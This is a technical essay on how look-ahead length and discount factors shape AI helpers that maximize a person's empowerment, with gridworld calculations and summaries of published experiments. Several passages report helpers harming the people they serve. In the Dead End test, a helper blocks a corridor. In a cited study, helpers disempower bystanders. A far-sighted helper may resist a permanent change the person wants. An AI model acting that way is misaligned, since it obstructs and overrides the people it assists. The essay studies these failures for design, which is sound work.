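# Choosing the time horizon for assistants that maximize human empowerment

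## Empowerment and the time settings a helper needs

Empowerment measures how much an agent's own actions determine what happens to it. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. In the simplest worlds, it amounts to counting the places the agent can reach. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a general-purpose drive for artificial creatures, which would keep their options open when they had no better guide. More recently, several groups have designed AI assistants, or helpers, that try to increase the empowerment of the person they work with, without trying to infer what that person wants.

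Every version of the empowerment measure requires choosing how far into the future to count the effects of a person's actions. A person can change much more over the next year than over the next second, so a helper that scores the next year will behave differently from one that scores the next second. Researchers use the words "horizon" and "discount" for several different quantities, so the choice needs to be described carefully.

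### Why leave the goal out

The usual approach to assistance is goal inference, in which the machine watches what a person does, estimates their goal, and helps them reach it. The best-known formal version is the assistance game, where person and machine work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how goal inference can fail. The machine may have a bad model of how people act, since people are not dependably rational, or the true goal may be missing from the candidates it considers. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adds that people sometimes do not know their own goals, or change them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from the argument that human goals cannot be determined from behavior at all, and presents a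 fully goal-agnostic helper, which holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment maximization in a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells. A simulated person wants to reach a goal cell that the helper cannot see, but is boxed in by four blocks that only the helper can move. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference got the person there in all 100 trials. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failed runs, the mistaken or unsure helper left a block on the true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, and the run timed out at 1,000 steps. A helper that maximized empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with two candidates that included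 the true goal. The case for maximizing empowerment instead of inferring the goal therefore depends on how good the list of candidate goals is.

In a second example from the same paper, a robot controls four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that maximizes empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A and D closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening them wouldn't increase the number of distinct outcomes the person can bring about. For the same reason, such a robot would clear a blocked hallway rather than carry the person down it. If it carried them, their own actions would no longer determine where they end up.

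### The definition

The standard form is n-step empowerment:

Eₙ(s) = max over p of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state. A is a sequence of n actions, one for each of the next n steps. S′ is the state after the last of them. The letter p stands for a probability distribution over the possible action sequences, in other words a rule for how often to pick each one. I is mutual information, the amount that A and S′ reveal about each other:

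I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The first term is an onlooker's uncertainty about where the agent will end up, before the onlooker learns which sequence of actions the agent picked. The second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much the agent's choice determines the outcome. Taking the maximum over p scores the agent under the most informative way of choosing, whatever it would do in practice. The look-ahead is n.

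Suppose an agent has two buttons and two lights. If each button reliably turns on its own light, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the buttons do nothing, it has 0 bits, and adding more dead buttons would not change that. If each button turns on the wrong light one time in ten, both lights remain possible, but the noise lowers the agent's empowerment to about 0.53 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that the formula simplifies in a deterministic world. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so no uncertainty remains once the sequence is known, and H(S′ | A) is zero. That leaves H(S′), which is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. The maximum is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so doubling that number adds one bit.

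Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that can step to any of four neighboring cells or stay put, and that senses only its own position. On an open grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. That makes 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five, so 5-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits wherever the agent stands. In their 10 × 10 maze, walls make empowerment vary by position, and 5-step values range from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) in the worst cell to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the best. The range is 1 to 2.32 bits (2 to 5 cells) with a look-ahead of one step, and 4.50 to 6.41 bits (roughly 23 to 85 of the 100 cells) with ten.

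The count also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid that the agent could push. When the sensor reading included the box's position, 5-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could bring about some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Without the box's position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. A helper's designer must also decide which parts of a person's surroundings to count, and changing n can't make up for leaving something out.

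The definition uses open-loop action sequences, which matters for people in particular. The agent chooses all n actions in advance and can't observe the world until the end. A driver who chose the next ten turns of the wheel and then shut both eyes would have far less control than a real driver has. Salge and colleagues accept this simplification because it makes the computation much easier. They expected feedback to change little in most scenarios, though they also cite a worked case in which it raises empowerment.

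The designer also has to choose n, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Du and colleagues call theirs a hyperparameter, a number set before the computation starts. Computing power often limits n. With noise, a program has to consider the action sequences themselves, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives their number as |A|ⁿ, where |A| is the number of available actions. Five actions give 3,125 sequences at five steps and nearly ten million at ten. A designer may therefore choose a small n for computational reasons unrelated to the person.

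### From an agent's options to a person's

To make a helper out of this, Du and colleagues changed whose empowerment counts. Their helper learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and comes to favor those that earn more reward, and its reward is

R = R_original + c · E_person(s)

R_original covers general duties such as avoiding collisions, E_person is the empowerment of the person in their present state, and c sets how much that empowerment weighs. Although the helper acts, E_person measures what the person could do next. For continuous systems, where one cannot count states, the proxy for empowerment is the spread of end positions from random trials started in the present state. This proxy is crude but fast enough to use with live players. Twenty people played a video game of landing a spacecraft with a software copilot, and landed successfully 33% of the time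 when the copilot's reward included the proxy, against 17% when it did not.

The original definition of empowerment measures the most influence a person's actions could have. Myers and colleagues instead measure effective empowerment, the influence those actions have given how the person actually behaves. Someone at a junction of ten corridors who always takes the third has an empowerment of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, under the original definition. Their effective empowerment is zero, because their choice is predictable and so carries no information. If they took the third and the seventh equally often, their effective empowerment would be 1 bit.

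Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use a hiker to illustrate the difference between effective empowerment and what they call potential empowerment, which concerns what an agent could do. A hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts from it. A hiker maximizing effective empowerment goes down the trails.

Myers and colleagues prefer the effective version partly because a program can estimate it from recorded behavior, without having to work out how a more capable person would act. They also see it as an advantage that the helper supports the outcomes a person tends to pursue rather than every possible outcome. But options nobody has used yet add nothing to the score, so a helper has no direct reason to keep them open. This is a flaw if the person's habits are a poor guide to what they will need.

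### The settings that share the name "horizon"

The simplest time setting is the look-ahead n, the number of steps between the present and the states that the score counts. With n = 5, a state that takes the person at least six steps to reach adds nothing to the score.

Some newer work replaces the fixed n with a random one. Instead of the state exactly n steps away, the score uses the state K steps away, where K comes from a geometric distribution with parameter γ, a number between 0 and 1. One way to picture it is a clock that, after every step, stops with probability 1 − γ and otherwise runs on. The average of K is 1/(1 − γ), which converts a discount factor into steps:

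| γ | Average look-ahead in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Papers differ on whether they count steps from one or from zero when converting γ to an average look-ahead. Ji and colleagues start at zero, so their averages are one step lower, 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. A geometric look-ahead that averages ten steps also differs from a fixed look-ahead of ten, because it mixes many distances and favours the near ones. At γ = 0.9, counting from one, more than half of the draws are seven steps or fewer, the most likely value is one step, and about a tenth of the draws are longer than 22. The value of γ still affects which situations score well. In gridworlds that Ji and colleagues divided in two by a narrow doorway, the middle of each half had some of the highest scores at γ = 0.5, while at γ = 0.95 the high scores followed the position of the doorway.

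In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) combine look-aheads in another way. They compute the n-step empowerment score for a range of look-aheads and add the results, using a factor λ that gives longer look-aheads less weight. They warn that λ resembles the discount factor in reinforcement learning but is not the same thing.

The discount factor γ here belongs to the helper. A helper that plans ahead adds up the person's empowerment now, at the next step, and so on, multiplying each later score by a further factor of γ. At γ = 0, it counts only the score its next action produces. At γ = 0.99, it will accept a hundred steps of poor scores for a lasting improvement, if the improvement is large enough. The formula 1/(1 − γ) gives the number of scores that effectively count, and each score has its own look-ahead. *When Do Intrinsic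 Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) distinguishes the two by using n for the number of steps inside a score and N for the number of scores in the sum. Counting later scores made a large difference for Myers and colleagues, whose helper did far worse at freeing a simulated person from obstacles with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9.

The helper's model can also assign a discount factor to the person, as Heitzig and Potham do explicitly. They replace the information measure with a count of the goals a person could attain, over a wide set of possible goals, and discount each goal by a factor γ_h for every step it takes to reach. They then raise each result to a power (they suggest 2), add the results, and take the logarithm. Before the logarithm, a goal that the person can certainly reach in 20 steps counts as about 0.67 of a goal when γ_h is 0.99, and about 0.015 when it is 0.9. So γ_h sets the person's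 time horizon, as n does in other measures. A separate number, γ_r, represents the helper's own patience. They say that a smaller γ_h shifts the weight to goals attainable soon, and a smaller γ_r shifts it to empowerment in the near term.

The last setting is the real duration of a step, which is easy to forget because it appears in no formula. Salge and colleagues model time as a series of discrete steps, and in a maze a step is simply one move, but on a real device it takes a definite amount of time. Five steps of a tenth of a second cover half a second, while five steps of a day cover a working week. A designer who halves the length of a step must double n to cover the same time and replace γ with its square root, so that 0.9 becomes about 0.95. Readers therefore can't convert a reported γ of 0.99 into hours or days unless they know the length of a step. Written text has no natural clock,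 and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not use a fixed n. Its assistant learns to supply the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, so the length varies from one passage to the next.

### A patient helper with a short look-ahead

A helper with a discount factor of 0.99 can still take a short view of a person's options. For example, suppose a person is on a long straight footpath, divided into cells, and can step west, step east or stay. A fallen tree blocks the path five cells to the east, and the helper can clear it.

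With a look-ahead of one step, the person can reach three cells, so the score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, with or without the tree. A greedy helper therefore has no reason to clear it. A patient helper, with γ = 0.99, adds up about a hundred future scores, but if it expects the person to stay near the present spot, each of those scores is also 1.58 bits whether or not the tree is there. The tree lowers the score only in the cell right beside it, where the person has two options instead of three. If the helper expects the person to stand there, clearing the tree gains 0.58 bits for each step they do so, slightly discounted. Opening up the path on the far side adds nothing more, since any cell there also scores 1.58 bits.

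With a look-ahead of ten steps, the person can reach 15 cells with the tree in place (ten to the west, four to the east, and the one they stand on) and 21 without it. Clearing the tree raises the score from 3.91 to 4.39 bits, so even a helper with γ = 0 clears it. A higher γ lets a helper wait for a better score, but it doesn't add options to the score that the look-ahead leaves out.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) works through a case with the opposite combination, in which the person's discount factor, γ_h, is 0.99 and the helper's is 0. The person gives an order, with a 10% chance of a slip, and the helper must decide how many times to ask for confirmation. It asks twice. The helper maximizes only the person's current power, but that power already includes the chance of getting the right result several steps later,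 so a few steps of checking are worth the delay. (The 2026 version also discounts the final round of confirmation, and with the same numbers the helper asks once.) If the person is impatient, which the model represents with a small γ_h, the helper does not ask at all.

### Which settings a formalism lets the designer change

Formalisms differ in how many of these numbers they leave free.

| Work | Distance inside the score | Helper's weight on later scores | Discount ascribed to the person |
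|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | n, set by hand | none | no separate person |
| Du and colleagues | T (their name for n), set by hand | its own γ | none |
| Schneider and colleagues | many look-aheads, weighted by λ | its own γ | no separate person |
| Myers and colleagues | random, from γ | the same γ | the same γ, in their theorem on reward |
| Ji and colleagues | random, from γ | the same γ | no separate person |
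| Heitzig and Potham | follows from γ_h | γ_r | γ_h |

Myers and colleagues need the time settings to share a single γ to prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward a person collects, and a designer with one number to tune has less to get wrong. But sharing γ makes results harder to interpret. Suppose someone raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in their formulas and the helper gets better at supporting long tasks. The improvement could come from a score that covers more of the future, a more patient helper, or the assumption that the person is more patient. Their test with a planning discount of 0 changed the discount in the learning algorithm but not the definition of the score, which shows that the settings can be changed separately in practice.

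A paper may define separate time settings but give them the same value in its experiments. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 gridworld, both discount factors were 0.99. In all five training runs, the helper learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and then step out of the person's way, without ever estimating where the person wanted to go. The result shows that two far-sighted settings can together produce a sequence of helpful steps, but it doesn't show whether those steps resulted from the helper's patience or from how far into the future the score extends.

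## Horizons too short: help that misses long projects

Long projects often reduce a person's options before they add any. Someone who enrolls in a two-year evening course gives up most of their free evenings straight away, and the jobs it qualifies them for open up only at the end. If a helper measures that person's empowerment with a look-ahead of 30 one-day steps, the course takes choices away and adds hardly any within that period, so the helper scores higher by keeping the evenings free than by helping the person enroll.

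The minimum look-ahead therefore depends on how long a project takes to produce benefits. If an action removes options now and opens more at step d, it can't score favorably until the look-ahead n reaches d.

### Finding the lower limit

Suppose a person stands at the end of a long lane of cells, next to an alcove two cells deep. A trolley blocks the lane four steps away from the person, and only the helper can move it. The only place to put it is the mouth of the alcove, where it would shut the person out of both alcove cells. The person can move one cell per step or stay put. The number of cells within their reach depends on n as follows:

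| Look-ahead n | Trolley left in the lane | Trolley moved to the alcove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 11 |

A helper that looks only at the person's score in their present cell leaves the trolley alone at any n up to 4, has no preference at 5, and moves it from 6 onward. At n = 4, moving the trolley brings the first new cell within range but puts two others out of range. The gains first outnumber the losses at n = 6, so d is 6 here. A designer who set n by the distance to the first benefit would set it too low.

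The same calculation works for other kinds of help. The designer lists actions that the assistant should be willing to take, then computes the score with and without each one at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until taking the action scores higher. The look-ahead has to be at least as long as the slowest action requires. The designer can compare the numbers of reachable states in a deterministic world, because the logarithm preserves their order, but has to compare the empowerment values in a noisy one.

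As with the fallen tree on the footpath, a smaller n is sometimes enough for a patient helper that expects the person to spend time beside the obstacle. With n = 3, a person standing beside the trolley can reach four cells if it stays and seven if it is moved.

### What the score leaves out

Salge and colleagues point out that, with a look-ahead of one step, an agent in a locked room with walls one step away would have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. An assistant that maximizes one-step empowerment therefore gains nothing by unlocking the door. In a room three cells wide and three long, a person in the middle can move in any of four directions or stay, which makes five outcomes, or 2.32 bits, the same as in the field. With a look-ahead of two steps (n = 2), they can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field. With n = 5, the numbers are 9 and 61, or 3.17 bits against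 5.93.

The score also leaves out objects that the agent can't reach within the look-ahead. When an agent is more than five steps from Klyubin and colleagues' pushable box, its 5-step score is the same as if the box did not exist. A helper would have no reason to bring the box closer unless the move brought it within range.

An empowerment score computed with a short look-ahead can still be a fair guide to what lies beyond it if the world is regular enough. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, cells with high 5-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to every other cell, including those more than five steps away. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv studied this link in random networks and in a grid with a pushable box. They found that local scores often reflected the structure of the whole, but not when the box lay beyond the agent's look-ahead. Salge and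 colleagues say that nobody has worked out in general when the link holds, and warn that the world just past the look-ahead could be completely different without affecting the score.

### The Door and Dead End tests

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) tested how the look-ahead changes what a helper does. The helper tries to increase the number of states that another agent can reach, and it doesn't know that agent's goal. The test used two small gridworlds. In Door, the helper has to open a door that stands between the other agent and its target. In Dead End, the target lies in a narrow corridor, and the helper can either keep clear or stand in the way.

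The experiments used look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps, each with a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7 for the helper. A run counted as a success if the other agent reached its target.

With a long look-ahead and the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door and kept clear of the corridor. With a short look-ahead and the lower discount factor, it followed no coordinated plan in the Door layout, and the other agent did not get through. The most troubling result came in Dead End, where a helper with a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor actively blocked the corridor. The other agent could have reached its target alone, so it would have been better off without the helper.

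The extra patience did harm because the short-sighted score treats a corridor as a bad place to be. In open space an agent has five one-step outcomes, worth 2.32 bits. In a corridor one cell wide it has three (forward, back and stay), worth 1.58 bits. Suppose the other agent is about to enter the corridor in three steps and will then remain there. From that point on, each one-step score is 0.74 bits lower than it would be in the open. Seen from the present, the total loss is

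0.74 × γ³ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the helper's discount factor. At γ = 0.1 this comes to less than 0.001 bits, and the helper has almost no reason to prevent it. At γ = 0.7 it comes to about 0.84 bits, which is well worth a few moves to get in the way. The patient helper can foresee that the agent will spend time in the corridor, but its score doesn't register anything good about being there.

A longer look-ahead shifts the comparison toward keeping the corridor entrance clear. Within 12 steps, an agent a few cells into the corridor can come back out and reach much of the open area, so it loses fewer options by going in. Blocking the entrance also puts the corridor's cells out of reach for an agent outside.

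These results make it risky to tune the discount factor γ before the look-ahead n. A designer who saw the helper ignore the closed door might reasonably decide that it was too impatient and raise γ. If n stayed short, raising γ could make the idle helper obstructive.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the same tests on AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, which had improved spacecraft landings in a study with live players. At the three main settings, no look-ahead worked in both layouts. AvE opened the door only at n = 3, but it left the corridor clear only at n = 1. A finer sweep in the appendix found a setting that did work:

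| AvE's look-ahead | Opened the door | Left the corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 to 5 | yes | no |
| 12 | no | no |

Only n = 2 passed both tests, and a designer who tried just 1, 3 and 12 would have missed it. AvE needs a horizon of at least two steps in the Door layout and at most two in the corridor. If the route to the door had been somewhat longer, there might have been no usable value.

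Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that AvE did poorly because its proxy mixes the options of both agents. Some of the spread it measures can come from the helper's own freedom to move. If so, a longer look-ahead adds more of both agents' movement to the score, and the person's share may not dominate. A designer using a proxy should therefore check whose options it counts before attributing bad behavior to n.

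A one-step look-ahead can be enough, as it sometimes was when Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their approach in a game of tag and a foraging game. The one-step version of their score measures how hard it is to predict the other agent's next move. A runner with a pursuer close behind has only one good direction to run, so its next move is easy to predict. Once the helper gets in the pursuer's way, the runner has several good directions, and the score rises. Because the runner has already learned to avoid moves that would get it caught later, a one-step score can reflect danger several steps away. This works only if the runner has learned well. If a person doesn't know that a door can open, the helper can't learn from their behavior that the door matters. Some tasks also need little foresight from the helper, such as the coding help in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which extends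 only to the programmer's next real decision.

### Minimum look-aheads in control tasks

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, looked for the shortest useful look-ahead in three simulated physical systems. Each system was controlled by a program that chose whichever action led to the state with the highest empowerment. The program had no information about the task.

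The first system was a pole hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so the program had to swing it back and forth to build up speed before standing it upright. The second was a bicycle that falls over unless its rider keeps correcting it. The third, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can push only at the hips. Its hardest task is to swing up into a handstand and stay there.

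| System | Actions in the look-ahead | Simulation steps covered | Action sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 3 | 125 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 12 | 125 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 20 | 243 |

With these look-aheads, the program swung the pole up and balanced it in nearly the same way as a controller given that goal explicitly. It kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and several of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. It also got the acrobot into a handstand and held it there, though one of its three available actions was a ready-made balancing routine that works only close to the handstand.

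In the bicycle and acrobot simulations, Jung and colleagues held each action for four simulation steps, so the look-ahead covered more time than the number of actions suggests. If the program could have changed its action at every step over the same period, it would have had to compare about 244 million sequences for the bicycle and 3.5 billion for the acrobot. Designers of helpers could use the same method to make a longer look-ahead practical. The helper would then consider only plans in which the person repeats each action for several steps, which suits walking down a lane better than typing.

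Jung and colleagues found the minimum look-ahead for each task informally and report knowing no better method than trial and error. The choice is difficult partly because the look-ahead interacts with the length of a step and the amount of noise. In continuous systems, noise makes actions indistinguishable in the empowerment calculation if their outcomes are too close together relative to the noise. Outcomes have little time to separate over a short look-ahead, so a designer who adds noise to the model may also have to lengthen the look-ahead.

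Trial and error worked because the researchers wanted the pole upright and could see whether it was. A designer who doesn't know what a person is working on has no such check. If n is too short, the program keeps maximizing its score without reporting an error, and the person's measured empowerment may look excellent while their project stalls.

Three to five steps may also be too few for people's projects. Jung and colleagues attribute their success with short look-aheads partly to smoothness. A pole that is slightly closer to upright is also slightly easier to control, so the score improves gradually, and a program that looks ahead only a short distance can follow that improvement. They contrast this with what they call gateways, particular places that give access to new kinds of action. A gateway typically affects the score only when it lies within the look-ahead.

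Their own example of a gateway uses a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a passenger waiting at one of four stops. They computed the taxi's empowerment with a three-step look-ahead. The waiting passenger raised empowerment at the stop itself and in cells up to two steps away. From two steps away, the taxi can reach the stop in two actions and pick up the passenger with the third. From three steps away, it has no action left for the pick-up when it arrives, so the passenger doesn't raise its empowerment.

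Much of what people work toward, such as a driving license or a work permit, adds little freedom until they obtain it and a lot afterward. For a helper with a short look-ahead, the score doesn't gradually improve during the months of preparation. The helper may value the license highly in the last few days but have no reason to support the lessons before then.

Lengthening the look-ahead is the obvious remedy, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n. Anthony and colleagues developed an approximation that Salge and colleagues call impoverished empowerment. The program examines all sequences of a manageable length and keeps a limited number that contribute most to empowerment. It then repeats the process from the end point of each one it kept, building much longer sequences. According to Jung and colleagues, the method can extend the look-ahead more than tenfold with a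 similar amount of computation. The risk for a helper is that the program may discard a sequence leading toward a gateway at the first stage, because the sequence may look no better than its neighbors until the gateway comes within range.

### Newer experiments

In 2025, *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* varied the look-ahead for agents that maximize their own empowerment as practice before learning particular tasks. Each agent practiced with one look-ahead and then learned to reach every possible goal in its environment. Practice sped up the later learning, but the benefit shrank as the look-ahead got shorter. The best look-ahead depended on the environment.

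This supports a lower limit on n and suggests that a value from one environment may not carry over to another. But a bad setting could do more damage in an assistant than it did in these experiments, where an agent that practiced with too short a look-ahead learned more slowly afterward. The helper in Dead End, for example, stopped another agent from reaching its target.

Two gridworlds can't show how common that kind of failure is. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests helpers in 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and checks whether helping one person takes power away from a bystander. With one of these sets, a helper that maximized its user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts. The same objective and abilities were harmful in some layouts and not in others, so a look-ahead that passes both Door and Dead End could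 still fail in many other layouts. The experiment varied the helper's abilities and objective. Varying n across the same kind of random layouts would give designers a failure rate for each look-ahead.

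## Horizons too long: options that stop differing

As the look-ahead n grows, the person's situations score more and more alike, until the helper can no longer use the scores to choose between actions. A designer who knows the minimum look-ahead might run into this problem by setting n far above it to be safe, for example at ten years, so that the helper certainly counts the jobs that an evening course opens up.

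### When every start reaches everything

In a maze of 100 cells, a person can walk from any cell to any other and can also stand still. Once the horizon n is at least the number of steps between the two most distant cells, the person can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so the score is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, in every cell. Salge and colleagues describe this uniform score for a look-ahead of 100 steps, but 99 are enough for any such maze because a shortest route never visits a cell twice.

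Most layouts go flat much sooner. In an empty room of ten cells by ten, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, and the score loses most of its value even before n reaches 18:

| Look-ahead n | Cells within reach from a corner | Cells within reach from the middle | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 21 | 59 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 90 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

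In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, the difference between the best and worst cells also grows and then shrinks, from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* maps another gridworld at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. The 32-step map is mostly uniform, so the paper's method combines many horizons instead of picking one.

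To find the upper limit, a designer can compute the score in a range of situations at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record the difference between the highest and lowest scores at each n. The look-ahead is too long once that difference is small compared with the error in the estimates or the other terms in the helper's reward. At n = 14 in the empty room, for example, a minor penalty for using energy could outweigh the gain from moving the person out of the corner.

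The limit also varies from place to place. In a closed office of three cells by three, every cell has the same empowerment at n = 4, while in the larger room empowerment still differs usefully between cells at n = 10. For this reason, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv doubt in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* that one fixed n would suit many worlds of any complexity.

### Why the score needs limits on sensing and acting

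Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of states the agent can tell apart. If one of these numbers is much larger than the other, empowerment may equal the lower limit in every state. In the 100-cell maze, a long horizon allows far more action sequences than there are cells, so the number of cells determines empowerment.

Salge and colleagues also describe the opposite case, an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions ends in a different state, because the state includes the record of actions. With five actions, the score is n log₂ 5, or about 2.32n bits, wherever the agent stands. A person locked in a small room would score the same as a person in an open field, since walking into a wall five times leaves a different record from walking into it four times and then waiting.

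They call both cases the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods at Troy, who had to act through human fighters with limited knowledge and power. An agent that can do or sense everything finds no structure in the world to guide it. They conclude that the score is meaningful only if the agent's sensing and acting are limited, and they leave open how to choose those limits.

Shortening n fixes the first kind of flatness but not the second, which occurs even at n = 1. The second kind could easily affect an assistant on a computer, because a document's edit history or a keystroke log records what the person did. A designer who finds a flat score should therefore check whether the state includes such a record before changing n.

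### From convenience to protection

A fixed look-ahead does not account for how soon the person can reach an outcome within it. With n = 100, a cell 2 steps away and a cell 90 steps away each add one to the count. Suppose a helper in the 100-cell maze could open a gate that cuts a walk from 90 steps to 2. The score is 6.64 bits whether the gate is open or closed, so the helper has no reason to open it, even if it is made more patient.

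More generally, help that shortens the way to an outcome from L steps to l steps adds that outcome to the count only if n is at least l and less than L. For the gate, n must be between 2 and 89. A designer can work out this range for each convenience the helper should provide and compare it with the minimum look-ahead for long projects. The two may not overlap. For example, no single n covers both the gate and a project that pays off only after 400 steps.

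Speed matters again if the model includes deadlines. If the gate leads to an office that closes in 50 steps, a person who has to walk 90 steps arrives too late, so getting served no longer counts as a reachable outcome. A designer who wants a far-sighted helper to save people time could therefore add deadlines to the state, but only those the designer knows about.

The indifference to speed comes from the fixed look-ahead. Ji and colleagues use a random look-ahead and prove that, in a world of discrete states, their score measures a kind of time saving. They imagine an agent that repeatedly tries to reach a later state, with each attempt lasting a random number of steps. The score reflects how much the agent reduces the expected number of attempts by committing to a suitable course of action instead of picking one at random each time. With γ = 0.95, an attempt has a 90% chance of lasting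 at least 2 steps and a 1% chance of lasting at least 90, so near outcomes count for much more than distant ones. With γ = 0.999, the chances are 99.8% and 91%, and most of the indifference returns.

Permanent losses lower the score even at a very long look-ahead. If a flood permanently cuts the person off from half of the 100-cell maze, the score falls from 6.64 to 5.64 bits, and no increase in n restores it. If the flood only forces a detour, the score at n = 100 doesn't change, however long the detour is. A helper with this look-ahead would ignore a daily inconvenience but work to prevent an irreversible loss. It may also resist a permanent change that the person wants.

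Experiments with shorter look-aheads show the protective side of this behavior. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), agents in a world of blocks maximize their own empowerment with a look-ahead of 15 steps. An agent that could dig but not climb usually stayed on the surface, because it could not have come back up. In another world, lava killed any agent that stood next to it. The agent kept clear of the lava without any explicit penalty for dying, because a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same principle to a computer-controlled game companion, which maximizes the player's empowerment and shoots enemies who are trying to kill the player.

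This protection has a gap because the score counts dead ends as options. If the 100-cell maze gains a pit that a person can enter but never leave, the person can reach 101 places and the score rises from 6.64 to 6.66 bits. A helper that looks only at the current score would leave the pit open rather than fence it off. It has a reason to build the fence only if it also plans ahead and expects the person to fall in, which would reduce their score to zero. The digging agent's score likewise counted the underground places it could dig to, although the agent avoided them. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent can return.

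### The cost of looking further

Long look-aheads also take a lot of computation. At ten steps, five actions give nearly ten million sequences, and the twelve actions of the block world give almost 62 billion. A look-ahead of 100 steps in the maze involves about 8 × 10⁶⁹ sequences, even though they lead to only 100 different cells.

A program can avoid most of this work when many sequences end in the same state. Anthony and colleagues extend sequences one step at a time and keep only one sequence for each state. In the maze, the program would keep at most 100 sequences at each step and try five extensions of each, so 100 steps would take at most 50,000 checks. The work then grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences. In a small world without noise, the score therefore goes flat long before the computation becomes a problem.

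When there are too many states to list, a program can estimate the score from random trials. For their block world, Salge and colleagues drew 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different places where the agent ended up. If a share p of all sequences leads to a certain state, m random trials find that state with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If 1% of sequences lead to a state, 1,000 trials will almost certainly find it. But on an open grid, only one of the nearly ten million ten-step sequences takes a person ten cells due east, so 1,000 trials have about a 0.01% chance of finding that cell.

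Like the walk due east, many human projects, such as finishing a tax return or a degree, require a long series of particular actions that random behavior almost never produces. Random trials therefore shorten the look-ahead in practice, whatever n the designer has set. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent using this method might not notice if it lost access to distant states that are hard to reach. They consider this attractive because the agent responds more to nearby trouble. But a designer who chose a large n to protect long projects needs the helper to notice such losses. The proxy that Du and colleagues used in their spacecraft game also relies on random trials, so it could have the same problem.

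The error can be large. Salge and colleagues placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing required four particular moves in a row, and a random sequence has a one in 20,736 chance of starting with any given four. Looking ahead ten steps was enough to show the benefit of crossing. Yet with at most 10,000 simulated moves per decision, the agent that used random trials started toward the bridge in 2% of 100 runs. The best of several tree searches, which run more trials on opening moves that have already led to new outcomes, did so in 52%. A designer who saw either agent stay on the platform might wrongly conclude that n was too small.

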